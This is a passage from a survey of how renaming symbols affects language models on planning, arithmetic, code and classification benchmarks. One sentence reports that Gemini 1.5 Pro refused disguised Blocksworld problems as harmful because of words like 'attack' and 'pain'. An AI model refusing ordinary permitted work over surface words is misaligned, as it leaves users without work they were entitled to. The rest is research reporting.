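3. It retrieves the notes stored with the most similar images, along with a measure of how good the match is.
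4. A controller receives only the notes and this measure, writes a new note to store with the current image, and eventually gives the answer.

The controller never receives an image's vector, so it can't learn a rule about a particular image.

Webb, Sinha and Cohen used 100 images of written characters and withheld most of them from training. The four tasks were to judge whether two characters were the same or different, find the pair with the same relation as a given pair, complete a set of three, and continue a pattern such as ABA with new characters. The table shows accuracy on the withheld characters.

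| Task | Characters in training | ESBN | Transformer | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same or different | 2 | 100.0% | 72.3% | 50% |
| Match the relation | 5 | 95.0% | 79.8% | 50% |
| Complete the set | 5 | 99.7% | 32.1% | 25% |
| Continue the pattern | 5 | 99.2% | 67.1% | 25% |

When trained on 15 characters instead of two or five, the transformer scored between 92.0% and 100% on all four tasks. It therefore needed more variety, as the diversity bound suggests, but much less than one might expect from the formula. It got 100% on same/different after training on five characters, for which ρ is only 2.5. New characters share strokes and curves with old ones, which probably helps. When a random transformation replaced the image encoder, the transformer did much worse, while the ESBN still generalised well.

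Besides the bottleneck, the ESBN's success depends on a step that rescales the image vectors within each problem. All the scores in the table come from runs that used this step. Without it, the ESBN failed to learn same/different and scored 50%, even with no characters withheld.

CoRelNet, from *On Neural Architecture Inductive Biases for Relational Tasks* (2022), applies the same principle more simply. It computes the similarity of every pair of objects and passes on only the resulting table. This nearly builds in the answer for same/different tasks, since vectors of equal length have the largest inner product when they are identical, and the network only has to learn a threshold.

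The Abstractor, from *Abstractors and relational cross-attention* (2023), computes r(xᵢ, xⱼ) = ⟨φ(xᵢ), ψ(xⱼ)⟩, with a separate encoder for each object in a pair. This lets it represent relations in which order matters, such as "greater than". It learned to sort objects faster than a transformer did. But separate encoders make the bottleneck less strict. If ψ produced the same vector for every object, r would depend on xᵢ alone, and information about a single object could get through the bottleneck.

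A common objection is that these tasks are too simple. Webb, Sinha and Cohen acknowledge that they deliberately made theirs easier than existing benchmarks, and Webb, Frankland and colleagues note that most of the work has been on same/different relations. *Disentangling and Integrating Relational and Sensory Information in Transformer Architectures* (2024) observes that such designs have mostly succeeded only on synthetic tasks. *Systematic Abductive Reasoning via Diverse Relation Representations in Vector-symbolic Architecture* (2025) suggests that they may struggle with more complex relations.

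I think the objection is serious for text. In "PERSON1 painted WORK1", the verb expresses the relation, and comparing the two entities doesn't reveal it. A network that passed on only the similarities between words would lose the difference between "painted" and "owned". The 2024 paper therefore combines attention heads that pass on relations with ordinary ones that pass on the content of the input.

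Building in the bottleneck may also be unnecessary. *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) reports attention heads in trained language models that work much like an Abstractor, although nobody designed them to.

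## Planning and arithmetic problems with renamed objects

The theory of templates shows that small transformers can learn to compare symbols they have never seen. But large language models have already learned what "stack" and "kiwi" mean. To find out how much they depend on such words, researchers change the words in a multi-step problem, keep its logic, and check whether the model still solves it. Renaming should change only the names in a plan and leave the answer to an arithmetic problem the same.

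### Blocksworld in disguise

Blocksworld is a classic planning problem in which a robot hand moves one block at a time to turn one arrangement of stacks into another. *PlanBench* (2022), a set of planning tests for language models, includes versions of Blocksworld that replace the usual names with misleading words or random strings. Renaming does not change the problem for a conventional planner, a program that searches for a sequence of actions.

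The table shows one action in both versions. The disguised terms come from *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models* (2023). A block is clear if nothing is on top of it.

| | Plain | Disguised |
|---|---|---|
| Action | Stack A on B | Overcome A from B |
| Must be true before | The hand is holding A, B is clear | Pain A, province B |
| Becomes true | The hand is empty, A is clear, A is on B | Harmony, province A, A craves B |
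| Becomes false | The hand is holding A, B is clear | Pain A, province B |

The prompt gives these rules for every action, so the disguised problem contains everything a solver needs.

Early language models rarely used the rules successfully when the names were disguised. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) tested ten of them on 600 problems with three to five blocks. Llama 3.1 405B did best on the plain problems, solving 62.6%, but it solved only 0.8% of the disguised ones. No model reached 5% on the disguised version, even with a worked example in the prompt. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused to answer on the grounds that answering would be harmful, presumably because of words like "attack" and "pain". A disguise can therefore add misleading meanings as well as remove helpful ones.

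*Chasing Progress, Not Perfection* (2024) reports that a model trained on planning problems, but not on the disguised domain, produced no valid plans for that domain. The model tended to ignore the new rules and give actions from ordinary Blocksworld, such as "put down object 1", although the problem contained no object of that name.

OpenAI's o1-preview, an early model that reasons at length before answering, was the first to do well. It solved 97.8% of the plain problems, 52.8% of those with misleading words and 37.3% of those with random strings. Valmeekam and colleagues used random strings in case the published problems with misleading words were in the training data. But they also wrote the random-string problems in the formal planning language PDDL instead of English, so the drop from 52.8% to 37.3% could be due to earlier exposure to the published problems, the strings themselves or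 the change of format.

### Three explanations of a drop

A model may do worse after renaming because it had memorised the original problems, relied on what the words mean, or has trouble processing unfamiliar strings. Random strings such as "xq7vb2" usually split into several tokens, and a model can easily confuse or miscopy them. To separate these explanations, one can give the same model four versions of the test and compare its results on each version with those on the next.

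| Comparison | What changes | What a drop would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Published problems and new ones with the usual names | Whether the model could have seen the problem | Memorised items |
| Usual names and familiar words with no relevant meaning, such as "amber" for "stack" | Whether the words help | Reliance on word meaning |
| Familiar irrelevant words and random strings | How hard the names are to process | The burden of unfamiliar tokens |

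The new problems have to be as difficult as the published ones, and the irrelevant words shouldn't suggest a different action the way "attack" does. Many studies compare published problems with randomly renamed ones, but that comparison can't separate the three explanations.

As another control, Valmeekam and colleagues gave GPT-4 a key for translating the disguised terms back into the usual ones. It still solved only 10% of the problems, compared with about 35% of the plain ones. If GPT-4 had lacked only the terms' meanings, the key should have removed most of the gap. It apparently had trouble applying the translation while it planned, a problem closer to the difficulty of working with unfamiliar terms than to not knowing what they mean.

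### Reasoning models on new planning problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) used much harder problems in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (first titled *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*). They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains, with up to 477 blocks in Blocksworld, and made a second version that replaced the names of all actions, properties and objects with random strings. A program checked every plan. The table shows the number of problems solved out of 360 and includes Gemini 3.1 Pro, a 2026 model.

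| Solver | Usual names | Random strings | Relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The near-total failure of 2024 was therefore a limit of those models. With every name replaced by a random string, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved almost as many problems as Scorpion Maidu, which won a category of the 2023 planning competition. (The planner is far cheaper to run.)

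Each model had one attempt per problem, so small differences may be due to chance. Gemini 3 Pro solved more Blocksworld problems with random strings (39) than with the usual names (35).

The problems were new in both versions, so memorised plans for particular problems can't explain the drops. But a model may recognise the type of problem and recall a strategy for it. Gemini 3.1 Pro's written reasoning shows that it often did this. It consistently identified four of the eight domains despite the random strings, and never identified the other four. For example, it recognised a grid with boxes to push as the puzzle game Sokoban.

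It fell from 104 solved problems to 97 in the four domains it identified, and from 141 to 134 in the four it didn't. If its success depended on identifying the domain, it should have lost more problems in the second group. The equal losses of seven are good evidence that it can plan from unfamiliar rules, although the domains differ in other ways too.

The remaining drop could come from the loss of meaning or from the difficulty of working with random strings. Gemini 3.1 Pro used many more reasoning tokens on the renamed problems and sometimes reached its limit of 65,536, so it may have failed some of them because it ran out of tokens. Raising the limit would test this. Replacing the random strings with familiar but irrelevant words would show how much of the difficulty comes from the strings.

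In these tests, any valid plan counts as correct, however long. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems* (2026) also considered how efficient the plans were. Gemini 3 Pro found plans close to the shortest possible, both in Blocksworld and in a version rewritten as an abstract graph problem.

Researchers still use disguised Blocksworld, but it is easy to leave the disguise incomplete. *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (October 2026) replaces "on" with "pred7" and "stack" with "act3" to test whether models can plan without clues from words. But the printed prompt contains the comment "Blocks planning domain", so a model could identify the problem without working out its structure.

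### Changing the names and numbers in arithmetic problems

The second well-known test uses GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 school arithmetic problems. Because GSM8K is public and popular, models may have seen its test questions in training. In *GSM-Symbolic*, Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) turned 100 of these questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each, changing the names (of people, places, foods and so on), the numbers, or both.

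Changing only the names had little effect on average accuracy, while changing the numbers lowered it more. In *AbstRaL* (Gao, Bosselut and colleagues, 2025), Llama 3.1 8B correctly answered 87.0% of the original questions, 87.5% with new names, 84.4% with new numbers and 82.4% with both.

Changing the numbers in a problem differs from renaming its objects, because it changes the answer and can make the arithmetic harder. Mirzadeh and colleagues also changed the problems in two other ways. First, they added steps. For example, a question about the price of a phone call gained a second price reduction after 25 minutes and then a discount on large bills. Second, they added irrelevant remarks. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, but o1-mini and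 Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185.

The table gives the accuracy of four of the 25 models. The last three columns build on the variants with new names and numbers.

| Model | Original 100 | New names and numbers | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant remark |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3 mini | 85.0% | 80.7% | 63.4% | 37.5% | 18.0% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
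| GPT-4o | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| o1-preview | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that language models match patterns from their training data and don't reason formally. The results from changing names and numbers are too weak to support this, since GPT-4o's accuracy barely fell. Adding steps makes a problem harder for any solver that sometimes makes mistakes. The strongest support for their claim was the large drops in accuracy after irrelevant remarks were added.

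### The statistical criticism

A score on the 100 original questions is imprecise. If a model gets 87 of them right, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 79% to 92%, which just includes Gemma's 79.1% on the variants. The ICLR blog post *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* tested whether each of the 25 models scored differently on the original questions and on the variants with new names and numbers. Three did significantly worse on the variants and one did significantly better. Taken together, the models showed some evidence of a decline.

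The variants also often have larger numbers, according to the article. In one original question a child has 62 toys, but the template draws this number from a range of 100 to 500. The article estimates that Phi-3.5 mini would get all three of the question's sums right 82.1% of the time with the template's ranges, and 86.6% of the time with smaller ranges that include the original numbers. That 4.5-point difference is most of the 5.9 points the model lost across the whole test, though one template may not represent the rest.

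In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under the critics' assumptions, but they reject those assumptions. They argue that a solver that understands a question should get it right whatever names it contains, so a model whose answers vary with the names lacks this understanding even if its average score stays the same. They show that Gemma 2 9B sometimes fails questions it had answered correctly before the names were changed. This shows that the model is sensitive to surface names, but not that it had memorised the original questions, since any slight change might alter a borderline answer.

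Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the open models with a method that accounts for some templates being harder than others. Eight models changed significantly. To check the effect of larger numbers, they measured the total size of the numbers in each question as

γ = Σ log₁₀ n,

where n runs over the whole numbers written in digits. The kiwi question has a γ of log₁₀ 44 + log₁₀ 58, or about 3.4, and multiplying both numbers by ten would raise it to 5.4. After the researchers corrected for γ, the drop was no longer significant in four of the eight models.

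They then changed the eight worked examples in the prompt to look for the cause in each model:

- Gemma 2B's drop disappeared when the examples first listed all the known quantities. It probably had trouble keeping track of which number belonged to which object.
- Phi-2's drop disappeared when the model wrote a Python program and a computer did the calculation, which suggests that its problem was arithmetic.
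- Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral 7B dropped only with the standard examples, and larger numbers explained little or none of it. Długosz and colleagues attribute this to patterns learned from the training data.

Memorisation is the leading explanation for only two of the 20 models, and even those two may instead be sensitive to the format of the prompt. The method can miss small effects, so the lack of a significant result doesn't prove that renaming had no effect. All the models had fewer than 30 billion parameters, and the findings may not carry over to larger ones.

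### Irrelevant remarks and newer models

The drop in accuracy after irrelevant remarks were added held up under the statistical criticism, since the ICLR Blogposts article found it significant for all 25 models. But people can disagree about whether a remark is irrelevant, and Mirzadeh and colleagues did not release the questions containing these remarks.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) therefore made new ones to test GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Opus wrote a remark meant to be irrelevant for each question, which gave 945 usable questions. GPT-5.5 then judged whether each remark could reasonably affect the answer, and classified only 117 remarks as irrelevant. One of these mentioned a discount for buying at least 50 anchors in a question about a smaller purchase. A typical rejected remark said that officials had later reclassified three of a basketball player's three-point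 baskets as two-pointers, which could well change the total.

On the full set of 945 questions, accuracy fell about as much as in 2024. On the subset of 117, it fell by 0 to 2 points, and none of these drops was statistically distinguishable from zero. The GPT-4o tested was the version available in 2024, so later improvements to the model can't explain why its drop disappeared. Much of the original drop may have come from ambiguous questions.

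This is good evidence that the newer models can ignore a clearly irrelevant remark, but weaker evidence about the 2024 questions. GPT-5.5 may have kept mainly the remarks that are easy to ignore, and the kiwi example isn't really ambiguous, because small kiwis still count as kiwis. A second model applied a looser standard and kept 36% of the questions instead of 12%. The drops on those were also indistinguishable from zero, so the result doesn't depend on one strict filter.

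### Rewarding a model for writing the formula first

Gao and colleagues tried to make small models less sensitive to such changes by training them to work out a general formula before using the numbers. One alternative is to train on many variants of each problem, in line with the theory of unseen symbols. AbstRaL uses each problem once, in abstract form. Suppose Li is 12 years old and Jung is 2 years older:

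1. A language model replaces the numbers with placeholders, so that Li is in0 years old and Jung is in1 years older.
2. The model in training divides the question into smaller ones and reasons in words and placeholders. It marks each calculation, here in0 + in1 = out0.
3. A simple program collects the marked calculations.
4. An equation solver puts the numbers back and finds that Jung is 14.

The method masks numbers and leaves the people's names in place. The model first learns to imitate 6,386 solutions in this form, which a larger model rewrote from GSM8K's training questions. It then learns by reinforcement, generating its own solutions and receiving two rewards. It gets 2.5 if the final answer is correct. It also gets

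1.5 × (1 − d / L),

where d is the number of symbols one must insert, delete or replace to turn its formula into the reference formula, and L is the length of the longer formula. If the model writes in0 × in1 = out0 for Jung's age, one of five symbols is wrong. It gets nothing for the answer, 24, but 1.5 × (1 − 1/5) = 1.2 for coming close to the right formula.

The table compares AbstRaL with ordinary prompting and with reinforcement learning on the unmasked questions. The last column uses GSM-Plus, another set of altered GSM8K questions.

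| Model | Method | Original 100 | New names and numbers | Irrelevant condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | Prompting | 38.0% | 34.0% | 22.7% |
| | Reinforcement, unmasked | 35.0% | 32.3% | 15.2% |
| | AbstRaL | 44.0% | 44.6% | 36.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | Prompting | 95.0% | 87.7% | 76.3% |
| | Reinforcement, unmasked | 96.0% | 88.1% | 81.5% |
| | AbstRaL | 91.0% | 90.2% | 82.3% |

The smallest model gained a lot on every test. The larger one gained 2.5 points on the variants but lost 4 on the originals, and that loss accounts for part of its smaller gap. Gao and colleagues suggest that prompting benefits from memorised questions, which would explain the lower original score.

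The larger model scored 90.2% on the variants with the equation solver and 90.0% when it did all the steps itself, so the solver isn't responsible for the gains. The reward for a nearly correct formula mattered much more. Without it, the same model scored 83.2%, less than with ordinary prompting. Reinforcement learning on the unmasked questions rewarded only the final answer, so AbstRaL's advantage over it may come from more detailed feedback as well as from the placeholders. Giving a model trained on unmasked questions a similar reward for its intermediate steps would separate the two effects.

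Placeholders also don't explain most of the improvement with irrelevant conditions. When Gao and colleagues kept the abstract calculations but removed the list of smaller questions and the reminders of which quantities each step needs, the larger model's score fell from 82.3% to 66.8% on problems with irrelevant conditions, but only from 90.2% to 88.1% on the variants with new names and numbers. Planning the solution apparently helped the model leave out the irrelevant conditions.

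The training also improved scores on some other tasks. The larger model's score rose from 43.7% to 54.8% on BBH, a varied set of difficult reasoning tasks. Its other gains were mostly small, such as from 83.5% to 83.9% on the mathematics benchmark MATH. The smallest model's score rose from 30.0% to 34.7% on MATH and from 21.0% to 26.3% on BBH.

AbstRaL also introduced some errors. Gao and colleagues examined 35 GSM8K questions that the larger model answered correctly with prompting but not after the training, and found that each error came from misinterpreting the wording. In one case, the model treated "go up to" as "go up by".

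The models tested had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. GPT-4o lost only 0.1 points when both names and numbers changed, so larger models have much less to gain on school arithmetic from this training.

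## Programs with meaningless variable names

Computer programs are an especially good test of whether a model depends on names. Programmers choose variable names for human readers, and renaming a variable consistently doesn't change what the program does. If a model follows the program's logic, it should predict the same output after a renaming. Researchers can also run both versions to confirm that the output is the same, which they can't do with a news article.

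Here is a short invented function in four versions:

```python
# Original
def count_adults(ages):
    adults = 0
    for age in ages:
        if age >= 18: adults += 1
    return adults

# Neutral placeholders
def method1(var1):
    var2 = 0
    for var3 in var1:
        if var3 >= 18: var2 += 1
    return var2

# Terms from an unrelated field
def water_roses(tulips):
    fern = 0
    for moss in tulips:
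        if moss >= 18: fern += 1
    return fern

# Misleading names
def find_oldest(ages):
    oldest = 0
    for age in ages:
        if age >= 18: oldest += 1
    return oldest
```

All four versions return 2 for the list 12, 30, 45. The misleading version is a conflict test, because its names suggest the answer 45.

Replacing the names with placeholders doesn't change how the function runs, but it hides the function's purpose. The renamed function counts numbers that are at least 18, but these could be ages or temperatures. The purpose depends partly on what the programmer wanted, and the names are legitimate evidence of that.

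### Describing a program and predicting its output

Le, Pham and colleagues (2025), in *When Names Disappear*, tested four language models on both purpose and execution. They took programs from ClassEval, whose Python classes resemble ordinary software, and from LiveCodeBench, which contains solutions to programming-contest problems. (A class bundles data with functions, or methods, that work on it.)

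For purpose, the models summarised each program, and GPT-4o graded the summaries. The table gives scores out of 100 before and after renaming.

| What the model summarised | GPT-4o | Llama 4 Maverick | Qwen3-Coder 480B | DeepSeek V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole classes (ClassEval) | 87.3 → 58.7 | 86.2 → 66.4 | 87.2 → 72.1 | 87.7 → 76.7 |
| Single methods (ClassEval) | 65.9 → 44.6 | 56.0 → 48.1 | 55.9 → 49.6 | 56.2 → 51.9 |
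| Contest solutions (LiveCodeBench) | 73.4 → 70.1 | 77.5 → 78.2 | 87.7 → 82.1 | 83.6 → 78.4 |

One ClassEval program implements the game Minesweeper. GPT-4o recognised the game from the original code, but after the renaming it only described, line by line, how the program updates a grid. The original names were evidence for the answer, so this result doesn't show that the model had used a shortcut. But an experienced programmer might recognise Minesweeper from the way the program counts neighbouring squares, so GPT-4o may have failed partly because it didn't infer the program's purpose from its structure.

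The contest solutions lost much less. Their variable names have a median length of about two characters, compared with eight in ClassEval, so there was less to remove. The purpose of a contest solution is also usually the algorithm itself, so the models still recognised a function that turns a string into a palindrome, whatever its variables were called.

For the execution test, Le, Pham and colleagues kept only programs with many branches. They required a cyclomatic complexity (roughly the number of decision points plus one) of at least 15 in ClassEval and 6 in LiveCodeBench, which left 37 programs from ClassEval and 96 from LiveCodeBench. Each model predicted each output five times. They used the three renaming schemes shown above and a fourth that replaced names with strings of look-alike characters. The table shows accuracy averaged over the four models.

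| Names | ClassEval | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.1% | 90.4% |
| Neutral placeholders | 81.4% | 83.5% |
| Look-alike strings | 75.8% | 76.3% |
| Unrelated field | 83.3% | 81.1% |
| Misleading | 81.1% | 87.2% |

The names add no information about the output beyond what the rest of the code provides, so a drop here means that the model didn't simply follow the program. It doesn't show what the model did instead. On LiveCodeBench, look-alike strings did the most harm and misleading names did the least, which suggests that the models weren't mostly guessing from what the names mean. They apparently had trouble telling the variables apart. Random strings similarly made disguised planning problems harder. On ClassEval, one program is worth 2.7 points, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

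Le, Pham and colleagues suggest another explanation, that familiar names lead a model to recall an output it saw in training. To test this, they had GPT-4o write new inputs that changed the correct outputs, then counted how often a model still gave the old output. With the original names, GPT-4o gave the old output for 13 LiveCodeBench programs. The number fell to 5 with look-alike strings and 2 with misleading names. For Llama 4 Maverick, the numbers were 9, 5 and 3. If the models had matched the old outputs by accident, the matches should have become more common with look-alike strings, because those strings made the models less accurate.

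This is good evidence of parametric recall, but recall can't explain most of the lost accuracy. Misleading names nearly eliminated recall in GPT-4o, but its accuracy on the original LiveCodeBench inputs fell only from 82.9% to 82.3%. DeepSeek V3 never gave an old output on LiveCodeBench, yet its accuracy fell 7.5 points with look-alike strings.

A further control is to shuffle a program's own names among its variables, which keeps the words familiar and changes only where they appear. The Face/Off test in *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) includes this control.

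### Students and small models

Le, Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?*, compared seven small models with 50 computer science students from an earlier experiment. Both groups predicted the outputs of 20 functions in Python or JavaScript, each under 15 lines. Besides renaming, the researchers used control-flow flattening, which cuts a program into pieces and adds code that decides which piece runs next. The table shows accuracy for the two strongest models and the students.

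| | Original | Uninformative names | Misleading names | Flattened | Flattened, uninformative names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Qwen 7B | 63.8% | 64.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% | 56.2% |
| SmolLM3 3B | 45.0% | 44.0% | 34.2% | 37.6% | 33.0% |
| All students | 40.5% | 38.7% | 38.0% | 34.2% | 31.1% |
| Most experienced students | 40.5% | 44.0% | 55.6% | 40.0% | 37.5% |

The other five models scored below 16% even on the original functions, which leaves little room for a drop.

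Uninformative names made almost no difference to the two strongest models, while misleading names lowered their scores by 12 and 11 points. This is nearly the reverse of the LiveCodeBench results. Variables are easy to track in such short functions, so the meaning of the names may matter more. The models were also far smaller. The effect varied by programming language. DeepSeek-R1-Qwen's score fell from 58% to 38% on JavaScript but only from 70% to 65% on Python.

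Le, Nguyen and Nguyen infer from the last row of the table that experienced programmers rely on structure instead of names. However, 15 right answers out of 27 would give 55.6%, and with so few answers the rise could easily be due to chance.

They also looked for confident mistakes, judging confidence by the probabilities that models assigned to their own words. Such mistakes were most common when the new names were far in meaning from the old ones and the model was also unsure at the names. In that group, 10% of answers (8 of 80) were wrong but confident, compared with 5% (10 of 202) when neither condition held. With so few cases, the evidence is weak.

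### Translating disguised programs and restoring their names

Companies sometimes disguise, or obfuscate, their code to make it harder to copy. In *Robustness and Trade-offs for Code LLMs on Protected Code*, Wen, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked seven models to translate disguised programs from four languages into Python, then ran the translations to check them. They disguised the programs in five ways, two of which rename variables. Averaged over all five, GPT-4.1's accuracy fell only from 92.9% to 90.0%, and Qwen3-Coder-30B's rose from 88.3% to 90.5%. Qwen2.5-Coder-14B's fell from 71.8% to 59.6%.

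Renaming did not lower the seven models' average score on the Java programs. They averaged 54.1% with the original names, 58.2% with names like v0 and v1, and 56.6% with random strings. A model can translate code line by line without knowing its purpose, so translation may depend less on names than predicting an output does. Renaming also did not remove every clue to a program's purpose, because the prompt specified the name of the Python function, which often describes the task in this collection of problems.

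Wen and colleagues then asked each model to restore the original code before translating it. In one binary search, the variables low, high and mid had been renamed a, b and c, and GPT-4.1 got the loop condition wrong. It succeeded after restoring the names. But restoration can also introduce errors, such as a loop that ends one step too early.

Overall translation accuracy fell from 90.0% to 86.8% when GPT-4.1 restored meaningful variable names. The restored names corrected 69.8% of the translations that the meaningless names had made wrong, but introduced errors into 8.4% of those that had stayed correct. Because far more translations had stayed correct, more were made wrong than were corrected. Wen and colleagues report a large net benefit because they subtract one percentage from the other, even though the two are shares of very different totals.

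Restoring names worked better in a harder task. *Natural Code Transformation Confuses Agents in Vulnerability Analysis* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a capable recent model running in the coding agent Codex, analysed security flaws successfully in 63.3% of cases with the original code, but in 23.3% after its names were replaced with confusing ones. Generating meaningful names before the analysis easily removed this effect.

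New variable names have to be based on what the code does. In the case study *Poisoned Identifiers Survive LLM Deobfuscation* (2026), Claude Opus 4.6 kept wrong but plausible names in the code it reconstructed.

### Detectors trained on VAR1 and FUN1

Researchers who train networks to find security flaws have long hidden names in the training code. *VulDeePecker* (2018) introduced a detector that works on small groups of related lines around calls to library functions. Its preprocessing deletes comments and replaces the programmer's variable and function names with numbered placeholders such as VAR1 and FUN1. Each name keeps the same placeholder within a group of lines, and the numbering restarts in the next group.

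Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020), in *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, investigated what the detector had learned. They used 39,757 pieces of code, 26% of which had a flaw involving a buffer, a fixed-size area of memory. A method that estimates how much each token contributed to a prediction often highlighted brackets, commas and the placeholders for numbers, which occur in both safe and flawed code.

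They also trained a simple linear classifier on sequences of three tokens. With both systems set to give false alarms on 2.9% of safe code, the classifier found 96.3% of the flaws and VulDeePecker found 81.8%. The classifier can't follow a variable from one line to another, so a model can score high on this dataset without following the program, by using cues that remain after the names are hidden.

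The preprocessing also replaced numbers, which removed necessary evidence. A program that copies 20 characters into a 10-character buffer overflows it, while one that copies 10 characters into a 20-character buffer is safe. If INT0 replaces the buffer size and INT1 replaces the number of characters, the two programs become identical.

Normalising names can still raise scores. In *RealVul* (2024), a study of flaws in PHP web applications, normalising the code raised F1 in most cases, by up to 14.06 points. But it lowered the score of one model, StarCoder2-3B, on projects absent from its training data, where removing project-specific names should have been most useful.

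### Training against one kind of change

An alternative to normalising the code is to alter the training programs without changing their behaviour, in the hope that a detector will learn to ignore irrelevant features. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tested how far what a detector learns this way generalises. They used six detectors based on pretrained transformers and 11 such changes, including renaming the function or its parameters, reordering the parameters, and inserting comments or code that never runs.

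For each change, they tested detectors trained on the original code, on code with the same change, and on code with a different change. They used CodeXGLUE, which contains 26,400 C functions, and the VulDeePecker data. The table gives averages over detectors and changes. Its last three rows show the difference from the first row.

| Training code | Test code | CodeXGLUE, accuracy | VulDeePecker data, F1 |
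|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 65.7% | 87.2 |
| Original | Changed | −2.5 points | −4.3 |
| Same change | Changed | −0.7 points | −0.8 |
| Different change | Changed | −3.2 points | −5.9 |

Training on the same change recovered 69.0% of the loss on CodeXGLUE and 66.2% on the VulDeePecker data, averaged over the detectors. Training on a different change made the loss 30.2% and 77.5% larger, respectively, but this was only an extra 0.7 points of accuracy and 1.6 of F1. The firmer conclusion is that training on one change did not protect against the others. Learning to cope with inserted comments, for example, did not teach a detector to ignore irrelevant features in general.

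*Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025) found a similar dependence on spacing. Detectors generally did best when the training and test code had gone through the same clean-up of spaces and line breaks.

When Risse and Böhme applied a random change from the set to each training function, leaving out the one used in the test, the detectors recovered part of the performance they had lost. This fits the theory of unseen symbols, in which more varied names in training improve generalisation. But several of the changes are similar, such as different ways of adding comments, so the one left out wasn't always a new kind of change.

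Renaming was among the least harmful changes, lowering accuracy on CodeXGLUE by about one point or less. Depending on the detector, reordering the parameters lowered it by 2.3 to 10.6 points, and adding a function that does nothing lowered it by 1.8 to 18.1. Risse and Böhme note that mapping names to standard ones could counter some of their changes. It would stop renaming from affecting a detector, but these detectors had little to gain from that.

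They also tested the opposite case, in which the text barely changes but the right answer does. For each flawed function in CodeXGLUE, they found the developers' fixed version, giving 26,200 functions in all. A fix may be as small as one added check, and most names stay the same, so neither the original names nor placeholders help much in telling the versions apart.

| Training data | CodeXGLUE test | Flawed and fixed versions |
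|---|---|---|
| CodeXGLUE | 65.7% | 43.4% |
| Flawed and fixed versions | 55.9% | 59.8% |

Detectors trained in the usual way scored below 50% on average, meaning they flagged the fixed versions more often than the flawed ones. A detector that gave both versions the same verdict would score exactly 50%. The best of the six reached only 52.7%. Training on the pairs improved accuracy on them, but it stayed below 60%, and these detectors did poorly on the ordinary test, CodeXGLUE. About 54% of its functions are safe, so always answering "safe" would have done almost as well.

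Some of the errors come from wrong labels. Risse and Böhme checked 100 functions labelled as flawed and found a flaw in only 68. They judged 23 to be safe and couldn't decide on the other 9. Wrong labels make a high score harder to reach, but they don't explain why the detectors favoured the wrong version.

A single function may also contain too little evidence to show whether it has a security flaw. Risse, Liu and Böhme point out in *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* that security researchers would often first want to know how the rest of the program uses the function. If a function is dangerous only when other code passes it unchecked input, a detector that sees just that function must rely on cues that happen to accompany flaws to do better than guessing.

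## Answer options whose names contradict their definitions

Names can mislead a model in multiple-choice questions as well as in programs when each option has both a name and a written definition. Typed decision models answer such questions without generating text. They receive a text to judge, a question and a list of options, and return a probability for each option.

The first of these models was TypeSafe AI's Jev, which entered early access on 15 September 2026 (*Typed Decision Models*, 2026). By October, a community index listed more than 170 decision models (*Commit or Abstain?*, 2026). One attraction is their low price. In *Evaluating and Benchmarking the System One Model Jev*, Deußer, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2026) sent Jev 346,009 requests for less than $10.

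The definition of an answer option is the rule that the user wants the model to apply. For example, a company might define the option "escalate" as "the customer is on the Enterprise plan and asks for money back". Nobody could guess this rule from the word "escalate", which only identifies the answer. A model that relies on the names will still do well on ordinary questions, where each name fits its definition.

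### Moving the names

Suppose a customer writes, "You charged me twice in March." The option names are then reassigned to other definitions, while the definitions stay the same.

| Definition | Original name | New name |
|---|---|---|
| Invoices, payments and refunds | billing | other |
| Errors, crashes and login problems | technical | billing |
| Anything else | other | technical |

The right answer is still the option defined as covering invoices, payments and refunds, which is now named "other". A model that answers "billing" has chosen by name, since that option's definition now covers errors and crashes. Answering "technical" is some other mistake.

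If the answer options are consistently renamed by a mapping π, a model f that uses only the definitions satisfies f(π(x)) = π(f(x)) for any input x. For example, if π renames "billing" to "other", a model that answered "billing" before the renaming answers "other" after it.

A person who saw this list might suspect a clerical error and choose "billing" too. The test therefore shows whether the name or the definition has more influence on a model, but which one the model should follow depends on what the user intended. Neutral names such as A, B and C avoid this problem because they don't contradict the definitions.

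### The decision head or the input format

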